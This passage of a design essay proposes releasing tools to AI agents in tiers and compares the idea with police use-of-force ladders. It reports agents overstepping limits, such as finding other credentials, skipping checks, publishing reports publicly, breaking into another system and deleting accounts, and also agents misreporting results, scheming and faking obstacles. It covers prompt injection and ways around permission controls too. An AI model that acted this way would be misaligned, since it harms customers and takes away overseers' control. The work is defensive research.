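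The critics are right about those policies, but they didn't invent the step-by-step reading. Terrill and colleagues quote an earlier researcher, McEwen, who described the linear approach as relying first on presence and moving to more severe force "if that fails". Colorado Springs chose its wheel partly so that officers wouldn't think in steps, and placed deadly force next to soft holds to make that clear. But its written policy still ranked resistance and matched force to it.

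The two approaches are also compatible. The Minneapolis Police Department's firearms policy, *5-312*, requires officers to keep reassessing with the critical decision-making model and to use the lowest degree of force necessary. Officers can't choose the lowest degree without some idea of which kinds of force are lower, so the cycle still needs a ranking.

### What the ranking leaves open

A department that has ranked its options still has to decide when an officer should move up to a more forceful one. In McEwen's description, the officer moves up when the last step fails, whereas in St. Petersburg's matrix the move depends on what the other person does. The difference matters even more for an AI agent. When someone ignores an officer's command, the officer learns something about that person, but when the ledger times out, the billing agent learns almost nothing about whether the account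 needs locking. ToolPrivBench's official measure in effect accepts a failed step as a reason to move up, which is why it missed so much needless use of powerful tools.

Whoever writes the ladder must also decide when an officer may skip a rung. Campaign Zero wants officers to exhaust every alternative before using deadly force, and 12 of the 42 departments that Shelfer examined most closely had some version of this rule. Minneapolis lets officers skip a milder option that would be "impractical or unsafe". Police need such an exception because a delay can get someone killed. A billing agent seldom faces such urgency, and if it could decide for itself that waiting was impractical, it might use the exception so often that the rule had little effect.

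Rules for de-escalating get less attention. Some ladders list ways to do it at each level, and Chicago requires officers to stop pointing a gun "immediately" once doing so is no longer reasonable. Such rules work only for reversible actions, such as an officer pointing a gun or an agent placing a hold that it can release when the ledger comes back. They don't help after an officer has fired or an agent has deleted an account that has no backup.

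A department has to decide what officers must record, and threats can make up most of the record. When San Francisco began requiring officers to report pointing a gun, those reports accounted for nearly 70% of all recorded force incidents in the first 15 months, according to Police Magazine's *Critics Slam San Francisco Police for Pointing Guns* (2017). The department also has to define exactly what counts as pointing a gun. Chicago officers filed 4,986 such reports in 2024, and 777 were unnecessary, for example because the officer had drawn the gun but kept it aimed at the floor. For the billing agent, the equivalent of a pointed gun might be a deletion request that software blocked, or a message warning a customer that the agent was about to lock the account.

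Someone then has to review the reports, and WTTW News found that Chicago's reviewers had a severe backlog. The department had not documented a single case of an officer pointing a gun without justification, although in over half of the 2024 cases the person had no gun. When reviewers of other force reports flagged a violation, supervisors corrected the officer only 3% of the time. The monitors warned that late feedback may concern an incident the officer barely remembers.

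## Least-privilege practice for agents

Software can check an agent's tool call before it runs and refuse it, whereas Chicago's reviewers judge an officer's decision to point a gun long after the incident. Engineers have built such checks on people and ordinary programs for decades.

These practices follow the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued that every user and program should have only the privileges needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Most researchers who now apply the principle to AI agents are concerned with attackers, so their results are less informative about an agent that locks an account because a ledger is down.

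### The rule in practice

Companies apply least privilege in several ways, which they can combine.

| Form | What it would mean for the billing agent |
|---|---|
| Role | It can use billing tools but not payroll tools |
| Task-scoped permission | It can place a hold only on the charge this customer disputes |
| Time-limited elevation | It gets the lock tool for ten minutes, then loses it |
| Separation of duties | It can propose a refund, but someone else issues it |
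| Two-person approval | Two employees must agree before it deletes an account |

An agent's role has to include the permissions for every task the agent might receive. Noyan objects in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent with fixed credentials therefore holds every tool during every task. Scoping permissions to each task avoids this, but someone has to work out what each task needs.

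Time limits address permissions that last longer than they are needed. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping to least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime. The billing agent could lock one account for a good reason and still have that permission during an outage a month later.

Separation of duties works well where a system can store drafts. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a two-step write, in which the agent creates a provisional record and a human makes it final. The billing agent could then mark an account for deletion, and the customer would lose nothing until an employee confirmed the deletion.

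Current guidance for agents mostly restates these ideas. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) note in *AgenTRIM* that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its list for language-model applications and tool misuse in its list for agents. Excessive agency can come from unneeded tools, overly broad permissions, or letting the agent act without approval. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* gives the example of an email summariser that can also send and delete mail. NIST's 2025 questions about how severe and reversible a tool's harms are can help a company decide which tools need the tightest limits.

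AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* advises companies to check every tool call against a written policy before it runs, considering both the agent and the user it acts for. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they limit which tools an agent has but don't check whether each call is authorised. A billing agent built that way could be given a refund tool to handle one customer's complaint and use it to pay anyone.

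### How much access agents have to spare

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications for *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. They found network operations in 1,438 of them and system operations, such as starting other programs, in 1,237. These applications typically run on the user's own computer with little isolation. The counts don't show how many of these operations are unnecessary, since a tool that looks up the weather, for example, has to use the network.

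*SkillScope* (2026) gets closer to measuring excess by comparing what software does with what the user asked for. It examined 68,312 agent skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) and found 6,590 (9.6%) that went beyond the user's task.

The most direct way to test whether an agent needs a tool is to remove it. *PRISM* (2026) did this with an assistant that had 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. One of the assistant's regular jobs was to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the tool for filing reports cut it to 8%. Removing the terminal, which could run any command, made no measurable difference. The agent used the terminal in 31% of runs when it was available, but read a copy of the logs with the file tool when it wasn't.

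A company that used a log of its agent's tool use to decide which tools the agent needs would have kept the terminal. The case study also comes close to the comparison missing from research on escalation, because it removes a powerful tool and records what the agent does instead. But nothing else blocked the agent, and the result covers only one kind of task.

### Four systems that enforce it

Four research systems show how software can enforce the rule: *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), AgenTRIM, and SEAgent, from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

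| System | Who sets the limits | When software checks | What follows a denial | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model drafts rules for each task | Every call | The agent gets an error and a suggestion to try something else | Attack success falls from 39.9% to 1.0%, with similar task success |
| MiniScope | A solver finds the smallest set of permissions and the user approves it | Every call | The call doesn't run | Tasks take 1–6% longer |
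| AgenTRIM | An audit labels tools by risk and a second model judges risky calls | Every step | The refusal goes into the agent's context | Low attack success; tasks take about 1.85 times as long |
| SEAgent | Developers label tools and write fixed rules | Every call | Software blocks the call or asks the user | Attack success falls from 39.1% to 0%; task success changes little overall |

The attacks in the table are *prompt injections*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. They come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

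In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the messaging service Slack, so the model that writes the policy proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy would allow any call the old one didn't. If it would, the change needs approval, but a change that only removes permissions takes effect at once. One of the emails says to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but the software blocks that call because no rule allows it.

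Only 6% of policy updates in AgentDojo needed approval. The 1.0% attack success rate assumes a careless user who approves all of them. When a human reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which was written before the agent had read anything an attacker could have tampered with. That policy alone cut attack success to 2.5%.

MiniScope uses a solver, not a language model, to decide which permissions an agent needs. It chooses from the permission groups that services such as Gmail already define. The agent starts with no access and submits a plan, the solver finds the smallest set of groups that covers the plan, and the user approves or refuses. When Zhu and colleagues gave the solver's job to language models, commercial ones found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open-source ones 20–34%. But MiniScope can't limit an agent more finely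 than the groups do. If a service put locking and deleting accounts in one group, an agent given permission to lock accounts could also delete them.

It can also be unclear which set of permissions is smallest. An agent could be allowed to read every customer's file or to refund one customer, and neither permission includes the other, so the company has to decide which risk it would rather take.

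AgenTRIM sorts tools into two risk levels. Reading is usually low-risk, and making lasting changes is usually high-risk. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps all the low-risk tools for that step. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only the tools for those calls. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call based on a short summary of the task's progress, without seeing the agent's reasoning. An agent can therefore get the delete tool by proposing to delete an account, and only the second model can block the call. Placing a hold on the account would probably count as high-risk too, so the risk levels wouldn't make a hold easier to use than deletion.

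Betser and colleagues also assume that removing a tool can never increase risk. This is sensible for attacks, because an attacker has fewer tools to exploit, but it may be wrong for the agent's own choices. Under the choice formula used earlier, the billing agent locks the account 38% of the time after its mild tools fail. If the company removes the hold tool as a precaution, the figure rises to 50%.

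SEAgent tracks where information has travelled. One rule blocks a sensitive action if it follows from unvetted outside content. In tests of ordinary tasks, it wrongly blocked only two, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. With SEAgent, accuracy in one set of tests rose from 70% to 75% on tasks needing one tool but fell from 79% to 71% on tasks needing two. In another set, average accuracy fell from 73% to 68%.

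### Attackers and the agent's own choices

Ji and colleagues state that they assume agents don't escalate unless an attacker prompts them. This is false for many models, which made over-privileged choices in ToolPrivBench with no attacker involved. SEAgent can miss this kind of escalation. If the customer writes to the billing agent directly and the company has labelled its ledger as trusted, none of the four rules tested would stop the agent from deleting the account after an outage. This is because no untrusted content is involved and SEAgent allows any action its rules don't cover.

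By default, Progent refuses anything its rules don't mention, so it would stop the deletion if the policy for the task left out the delete tool, whatever the agent's reason for deleting the account. But the 1.0% figure measures how often attackers succeed, not how often Progent misses an agent's own excesses. The policy also depends on the judgment of the model that drafts it, which might treat a lock as a reasonable way to stop a disputed charge.

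MiniScope's guarantee carries over best because it doesn't depend on trusting the model or the data the model reads. An agent can't use a permission the user hasn't granted, whether it is under attack or has made a bad decision. But the guarantee is weaker if the user grants permissions without paying attention.

### People who click "approve"

Asking a human before every risky action may be less safe than it sounds. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

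Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not risking their own code, so developers at work may be more careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, a control that misses most of the clearly dangerous commands is a poor final safeguard.

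Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which can do nearly everything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about the quality of the plan rather than its safety. Still, a company might get more careful answers by asking users a few large questions instead of many small ones. MiniScope may ask too often to get careful answers, since its confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60% in three simulated months of Gmail use, depending on the type of user.

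### A classifier in place of the prompt

In August 2026, Anthropic began making a classifier the default on several Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the classifier works. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check. A language model checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions, first making a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks that action again with more careful reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

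Anthropic tuned this design to catch an agent's own overeager or mistaken choices. Several of the cases behind it began with an obstacle. One agent got a login error and searched for other credentials. Another failed a check before releasing software and retried with a setting that skipped it. A third couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public site.

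| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Blocked 89% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to escalation, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

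Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

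### What permission checks leave open

All these controls limit what an agent can do. As *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* points out, they leave the agent free to pick the most powerful tool it is allowed to use. They can also hide an agent's forbidden attempts. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), which tests a hotel agent that should see only one hotel's data, addresses this by taking its results from the tool server's log and recording attempts separately from successes, so that an attempt the software blocked isn't counted as restraint by the agent.

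A command shell, like a browser, can let an agent do things that its list of permissions was meant to prevent. Anthropic's classifier therefore judges a command by what it would do. If an agent writes a harmful program to a file and then runs it, the classifier examines the program, and it ignores users' rules that would allow any Python program to run. If the agent doesn't need a shell, as in the PRISM case, removing it is simpler and more reliable than checking its commands.

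An agent can also do harm through small, permitted steps, like the split payments in the simulated bank, and catching these requires a limit on the running total. Noyan proposes banning combinations of tools that are dangerous only when used together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about companies with several agents, whose separate permissions may add up to something nobody meant to allow.

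The least studied drawback is that every denial is an obstacle the agent may try to get around. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of these systems should report wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. To measure escalation, they should also report what the agent does after a denial. At Anthropic's wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls is blocked about 40 times. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents respond to such blocks with a harmful workaround, so assume one time in 20, a figure invented for illustration. If the classifier misses 17% of those workarounds, the blocks would cause about one harmful action in every 29,000 calls.

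The message an agent receives after a denial could change that number. Progent's default message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and finish the task. This is harmless when every remaining tool is mild, but it is poor advice for a billing agent whose hold has just failed and which still has a lock tool. Claude Code's message tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands the decision to a human, or ends the run if no one is available.

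## A design for releasing tools in steps

Telling a blocked agent to look for a safer path is weak protection if the agent still has a lock tool. Under *graduated provisioning*, a company gives an agent low-severity tools first and releases stronger ones only when stated conditions are met. The version proposed below for the billing agent takes many of its parts from earlier proposals, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

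### Earlier proposals

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends "graduated agency" with three levels. Software may carry out low-risk actions automatically, a human must confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones need independent verification. Something other than the model decides what is authorised. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data. Its levels depend on an action's risk, not on the agent's reason for taking it.

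The most similar design is in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026). The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, within limits its owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time. A loan uses more of the budget if the permission is powerful, if it would bring the agent close to a forbidden combination, or if the agent keeps asking. The agent automatically loses the borrowed permission when the loan expires. The paper illustrates the idea with a short simulation and leaves testing it to others.

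Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) come nearest to testing this design in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They work for Skilder, which makes a system of this kind. An agent first sees a short list of roles, such as first-line support, and gets a role's tools only when it opens that role. In one simulated conversation, a user asked for ordinary support, then claimed that a manager had approved deleting some user accounts. When six models had every tool from the start, they made a destructive call in 23 of 60 runs. None did when the administrator role was out of reach, but that result was guaranteed because the software refuses the call. The agent decides when to open a role and keeps its tools for the rest of the conversation. The billing proposal adds conditions for getting a tool and a limit on how long the agent keeps it.

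### Five tiers

| Tier | Tools | Limits | How the agent gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read records | This customer only | At the start of every case |
| 2 | Message the customer, annotate the case | The customer who complained, and nobody else | At the start of every case |
| 3 | Place a temporary hold | The disputed charge, for up to three days and $200 | Software releases the tool |
| 4 | Refund a charge, lock an account | No more than the disputed amount; locks lapse after 24 hours | An employee approves, then software releases the tool |
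| 5 | Delete an account, pay someone outside the company | The agent can only draft the action | One employee carries it out and a second confirms it |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a similar five-level scale based on whether someone can restore what an action changed. Their software assigns the strictest level to any tool it doesn't recognise, which is a sensible default here too. But their scale also puts any message to an outsider at that level, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. That would rank "we are looking into this" alongside deleting an account. Waghmare and Sufi warn against using reversibility as a substitute for severity, so the tiers above also depend on how large an action is and how many people it affects.

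Messages can still do serious harm, as the simulated blackmail showed, so tier 2 lets the agent write only to the customer who complained.

Sorting tools into tiers takes judgment. When Sufi rated 148 tools with help from an AI, only 75 ratings matched the draft levels, and 67 were higher. A company should have two people sort its tools separately and use the higher tier when they disagree. It should also keep deletion in tier 5 even if it has backups, because in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring an old copy could erase later changes.

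### The release rule

Software outside the agent applies these steps.

1. Open each case with tiers 1 and 2 and a way to refer the case to a human.
2. When a call fails or the agent requests a stronger tool, find the cause from error codes, permission records and a list of what each tool can do. Ignore the agent's explanation.
3. If the failure is temporary, retry after 1, 5 and 15 minutes, then wait for the service to recover. Never raise the tier because of it. If waiting would miss a deadline, refer the case.
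4. If the list shows that no tool the agent has can do what the case requires, release one suitable tool from the next tier, subject to the approvals in the table.
5. If a person or a permission system has denied the action, or the cause is unclear, refer the case and release nothing.
6. Take a released tool back after one use or ten minutes.
7. Before each release and each call, check running totals for the customer and for all of the company's agents together. If the action would exceed a cap, refer the case.
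8. Log every request for tier 4 or 5, including those that the software refuses and those that the agent never follows up.
9. Skip a tier, and the approval, only if the case passes the emergency test.

The emergency test has four conditions. Records that the agent can't alter must show that serious harm is under way. The harm must be likely to grow before an on-call employee can answer. The tools the agent already has must be unable to stop the harm, and the stronger tool's effect must be easy to reverse. Under this test, an agent could lock an account but never delete one or pay an outsider.

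In this design, the agent moves up to stronger tools only when the company's own list shows that the milder ones can't do the job even if they work reliably. A failure alone never justifies moving up, so the design avoids a problem that critics saw in police use-of-force ladders, where a failed step seems to justify the next one.

The caps cover all agents together because an outage affects all of them at once. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted them all to buy, every order was within its own limit, but together they exceeded the company's limit by 2.4 times on average. A shared running total kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into smaller ones, all of it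 got past the individual limits, but only $459,000 got past the shared one.

### The ledger failure, step by step

Suppose a customer reports on Tuesday afternoon that the company is about to charge them $40 twice.

| Time | What happens | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | The agent looks up the charges and the ledger times out | Retries at 16:01, 16:06 and 16:21, without success |
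| 16:22 | The agent requests the lock tool, to stop any payment | Refuses, because an outage doesn't raise the tier, and logs the request |
| 16:23 | The agent requests the hold tool | Sees in the payment system that the charge will go out at midnight and that no tool in tiers 1 or 2 can pause it; releases the hold tool for that charge |
| 16:24 | The agent holds the charge and tells the customer | Takes the hold tool back |
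| 18:10 | The ledger recovers and the agent confirms the duplicate | Finds that no tool cancels a charge, and refers the case to an employee |

The outage and the approaching charge are separate obstacles. Waiting deals with the outage, but the agent would still have no way to pause the charge if the ledger were working, because its tools only let it read and send messages.

If the ledger had returned a permission error instead, the software would have immediately referred the case to an employee, who could have approved the hold. If nobody had answered by midnight, the customer would have overpaid by $40 and been refunded later, which is annoying but doesn't meet the test for an emergency.

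### How good the evidence is for each part

In the table, "direct" means someone has tested the element on AI agents and measured the agents' behavior. "By analogy" means the evidence comes from people, ordinary software or a related problem.

| Element | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Retry temporary failures | Agents used powerful tools far less when nothing failed | Direct |
| Start with mild tools | 23 destructive runs in 60 against none, in Stettler and colleagues' simulation | Direct, but with a pushy user instead of a failed tool |
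| Release a tool only after set conditions | The same researchers' test of early refunds | Direct |
| Keep referral available | An exit sharply reduced cheating by OpenAI's models in ImpossibleBench | Direct |
| Have an employee approve tier 4 | Professional testers missed most dangerous commands | Direct, and discouraging |
| Let software classify the obstacle | Agents misreport what happened after a tool fails | By analogy |
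| Move up one tier at a time | Police ladders, with mixed results | By analogy, and weak |
| Make releases expire | Long-standing security practice | By analogy |
| Cap running totals | Mohammadi's simulated purchasing | By analogy |
| Log unused requests | Fewer deaths where police must report pointing a gun | By analogy |
| Refer after any denial | Some blocked agents tried a variation of the same action | Untested as a remedy |
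| Emergency test | None | Untested |

Retrying has the best support. If software retried once before showing the agent an error, the agent would see no failures in any ToolPrivBench task, and two small Qwen models seldom used powerful tools when nothing failed. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* also reports that an instruction that included advice to retry helped seven of the eight models finish more tasks using only mild tools. GPT-5.2's share rose from 50.9% to 68.9%.

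Software retries also help agents that give up too soon. *ComplexMCP* (2026) attributes GPT-5's mediocre score partly to a habit of abandoning tasks after a temporary error. Retries are also easy to add. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) names two agent-building frameworks with ready-made retry features, LangChain and Google's ADK. ADK's feature retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the agent guidance on reflecting on the failure. However, an outage can outlast three retries, and the agent then faces the same choice as before.

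The refund experiment is the closest test of the release rule. Stettler and colleagues had agents handle a customer's complaint about an outage. Company policy required them to open a ticket, offer a month's extension and then offer a credit before refunding anything. When agents had only the written policy, they refunded too early in 5 of 30 runs. When software enforced the policy, it blocked every early refund by design. Agents still attempted an early refund in 12 of those 30 runs, and in 8 of the 12 they went on to make a valid one. Overall success barely changed, at 24 of 30 runs compared with 25.

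In another of their scenarios, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund from an agent that could refund at most $500. No agent exceeded the cap, but in 9 of 60 runs the agent paid out $500 that nobody had asked for. Because an agent can respond to a cap by offering the full amount it allows, tier 4 limits a refund to the disputed amount and requires approval even for small sums.

The case for letting software classify obstacles is that agents can misreport failures. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that report success after a required tool has failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that state results they never obtained. It also reports that two language models judging the same behaviour agreed only moderately, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Comparing the agents' answers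 with known facts gave 0.91. At the billing company, error codes can serve as the known facts.

Expiring access has a long history in ordinary computing. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares it to `sudo`, a Unix command that gives a user extra rights for a particular job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's access change as its task does, and that any wider access require explicit authorisation. Neither source measures whether expiry makes an agent less likely to escalate.

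### What it might cost

Suppose 500 of the billing agent's tasks run into an obstacle, and 10% of them end in a needless severe act, such as locking out a customer, that costs $400 to fix. Those 50 acts cost $20,000. If releasing tools in steps cuts the rate to 1%, the 5 remaining acts cost $2,000. If each of the 500 blocked tasks also requires a referral that takes $6 worth of an employee's time, the referrals add $3,000, for a total of $5,000.

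These figures are invented, but they show when the scheme would save more than it costs. If it always prevents nine tenths of needless acts, it saves 0.9 × *p* × $400 per blocked task, where *p* is the original rate of needless acts. That exceeds the $6 cost of a referral when *p* is above about 1.7%.

| Original rate of needless severe acts | Net saving on 500 blocked tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% | $15,000 |
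| 5.7% | $7,260 |
| 1.5% | −$300 |

The lower two rates are how often GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a powerful tool too early in the ToolPrivBench rerun. For an agent as cautious as Claude, the scheme would lose a little money. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) also supports the 10% figure as a plausible rate. It found that eight models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases in simulated economic tasks, with GPT-5.4 at 10.7%. But neither study counted acts that cost $400, so a company should measure its own rate before spending much on the scheme.

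The example assumes that every blocked task is referred to an employee, which is pessimistic. If software resolves four fifths of the obstacles by waiting, only 100 tasks need an employee and the threshold falls to about 0.33%. The assumed nine-tenths reduction in needless acts is optimistic. If they fell by only 28%, as police use of force did in Louisville, the threshold would rise to 5.4%. The example also leaves out the cost of tasks that the agent finishes late or not at all.

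### Delay in a real emergency

The emergency test is for cases such as a thief taking over a customer's account on a Saturday night and spending the credit stored in it. Holding one charge wouldn't stop the others, and the employee who approves locks may be asleep. The company's records would show a new device, a changed email address and a run of purchases, so the software could give the agent the lock tool without relying on what the agent says. A mistaken lock would keep the customer out of the account for up to 24 hours.

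The test will miss emergencies that don't appear in the records, such as when a customer writes that a violent former partner can see their address. The agent can only refer such a case, so the company needs someone on call who can act on it.

Shared caps cause a different delay because they restrict the most when many customers need help at once. In Mohammadi's simulation, the budget allowed all the routine purchases attempted before the rush but only 14% of those attempted during it. If thieves attacked hundreds of accounts in one night, a low cap on locks would leave most customers unprotected. Mohammadi proposes a separate emergency allowance, which a designated authority grants and auditors can review later. A company could also set a high cap on short locks and a low one on refunds, since a lock is easier to reverse.

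### Agents that present obstacles

If an agent gets more tools when it hits an obstacle, it has a reason to find obstacles. It might describe a working tool as broken, or break the tool by sending bad requests. It can also create an obstacle unintentionally. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by mistake and then broke into somebody else's system.

The release rule removes the easiest way for an agent to unlock more tools, because a temporary failure never unlocks anything. An agent that overloads the ledger with requests only has to wait longer. Exaggerating the problem doesn't help either, since the software reads the ledger's own error codes. Parkinson and colleagues apply the same principle to referrals, which they would write from trusted records rather than from the agent's account.

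A missing capability is easier to fake. Suppose the agent records a complaint about a duplicate charge as a request to close the account. No mild tool can close an account, so the list would justify releasing a stronger one. Having the customer choose the type of complaint on a form mostly prevents this, but some customers will choose wrongly, and others will write about two problems at once. If a language model interpreted their messages, the agent could try to persuade that model.

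Repeated requests are a warning sign, and Parkinson and colleagues raise the price of each new one by a factor of

1 + 0.25 × Σ 2^(−*t*/30),

where *t* is the number of minutes since each earlier request, including refused ones. An agent that has just asked for the lock tool three times would pay 1.75 times the normal price for its fourth request, and the surcharge halves every half hour. The formula can't distinguish an agent that is angling for access from one caught in a long outage. For the billing agent, it would be better to refer the case after a third refused request.

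Nobody seems to have tested whether agents learn to produce obstacles under a rule like this. The risk is probably greatest if a company trains its agent while the rule is in effect and rewards it for closing cases, because the agent could then learn which obstacles lead to stronger tools.

### Tired approvers

The scheme relies on employees for tiers 4 and 5, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of its 16 users had chosen "always allow" before the study just to make prompts go away, and only 3 had read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) linked 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files to user review. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval.

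*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cautions that asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless benchmark runs and found that their reversibility gate would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. The billing agent can place holds without asking, so most disputes should need no approval. Moving small refunds out of tier 4 would save reviewers time, but it would also remove the check that stops agents from paying out up to the cap.

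Better prompts might also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a prompt should make clear whether the action can be undone. Parkinson and colleagues would combine related requests. In their example, the owner makes one decision about 22 private code repositories instead of 22 separate decisions.

A company can also check whether its reviewers are paying attention. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting a minimum review time for important decisions and planting errors to see how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers at the billing company approve most of the planted lockouts, tier 4 approval gives little protection, and an employee should carry out those actions instead.

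### Simply keeping the tools back

The simplest alternative is never to give the agent a high-impact tool. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable or evasive it becomes. Withholding the tool also means there is no release rule for the agent to fool.

In the cost example, withholding the severe tools costs less than releasing them in steps. If the agent never has them and refers all 500 blocked tasks, the company pays $3,000 for referrals and nothing for severe acts, compared with $5,000 under release in steps. But employees then have to make the legitimate refunds and lock the right accounts themselves. If 50 of the 500 tasks need such an action, release in steps is cheaper only if each action costs over $40 more to do by hand. If 400 tasks need one, the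 threshold falls to $5.

This suggests that a company should withhold a tool by default and release it in steps only if it is often legitimately needed, or if nobody is available to act in time. Small refunds may meet the first condition and emergency locks the second. Deletion meets neither, and tier 5 already withholds it in practice.

The comparison assumes that employees never lock the wrong account. It also assumes that withholding a tool works, but under both approaches it won't if the agent can do the same thing through a browser.

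### An experiment that would settle more of this

How much releasing tools in steps can achieve depends on whether a severe tool changes an agent's behaviour even when the agent doesn't use it. A 2026 study of *scheming*, in which an agent secretly pursues goals of its own, suggests that the tool set can matter a lot. The researchers first used prompts designed to provoke scheming. Removing a single tool then cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 7%, according to a summary by Elstner and co-authors, or to 3%, according to the abstract reposted by Science to Startup. The drop could be due entirely to lost opportunity, if the agent needed the missing tool to scheme.

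To separate tendency from opportunity, researchers could give the billing agent one of four tool sets.

| Tool set | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Mild only | Reading, messaging and holds, plus harmless extra tools that make the list equally long |
| With high-impact tools | The same mild tools, plus refund, lock and delete |
| With referral | All of the above, plus a way to hand the case to a human |
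| Released in steps | The mild tools and referral, with the rest under the release rule |

The extra tools in the first set matter because irrelevant additions can change behaviour too, as response-time labels did for DeepSeek-v3.2. All four agents start with the hold tool so researchers can compare how they use it.

The experiment would then test each tool set under three conditions: a ledger that works, one that stays down through all the retries, and one that returns a permission error. That makes 12 arms. A missing capability would need a separate test, because a severe tool might be the right choice in that case.

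Researchers would mainly measure how severely the agent uses the tools that every arm has. The hold tool must therefore allow holds that are broader or longer than necessary. For example, it could let the agent hold one charge or all of a customer's charges, for one to thirty days. Software would log the agent's request before applying any cap. If agents with a delete tool place more needlessly broad holds than agents without one, that supports the tendency claim, because both groups could have placed the same holds. Researchers would count refunds, locks and deletions separately, as evidence about opportunity and selection.

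An agent that deletes the account straight away never places a hold, so adding a delete tool can make broad holds rarer without changing the odds between narrow and broad ones. Suppose agents with mild tools place a narrow hold in 60% of runs and a broad one in 10%. If adding a delete tool turns a tenth of each group into deletions, the figures become 54% and 9%. The odds are still 6 to 1, as the choice formula predicts when there is no tendency effect. Researchers should therefore compare the odds. If many runs end in deletion, they should also calculate the result twice, counting those runs first as broad holds and then as narrow ones.

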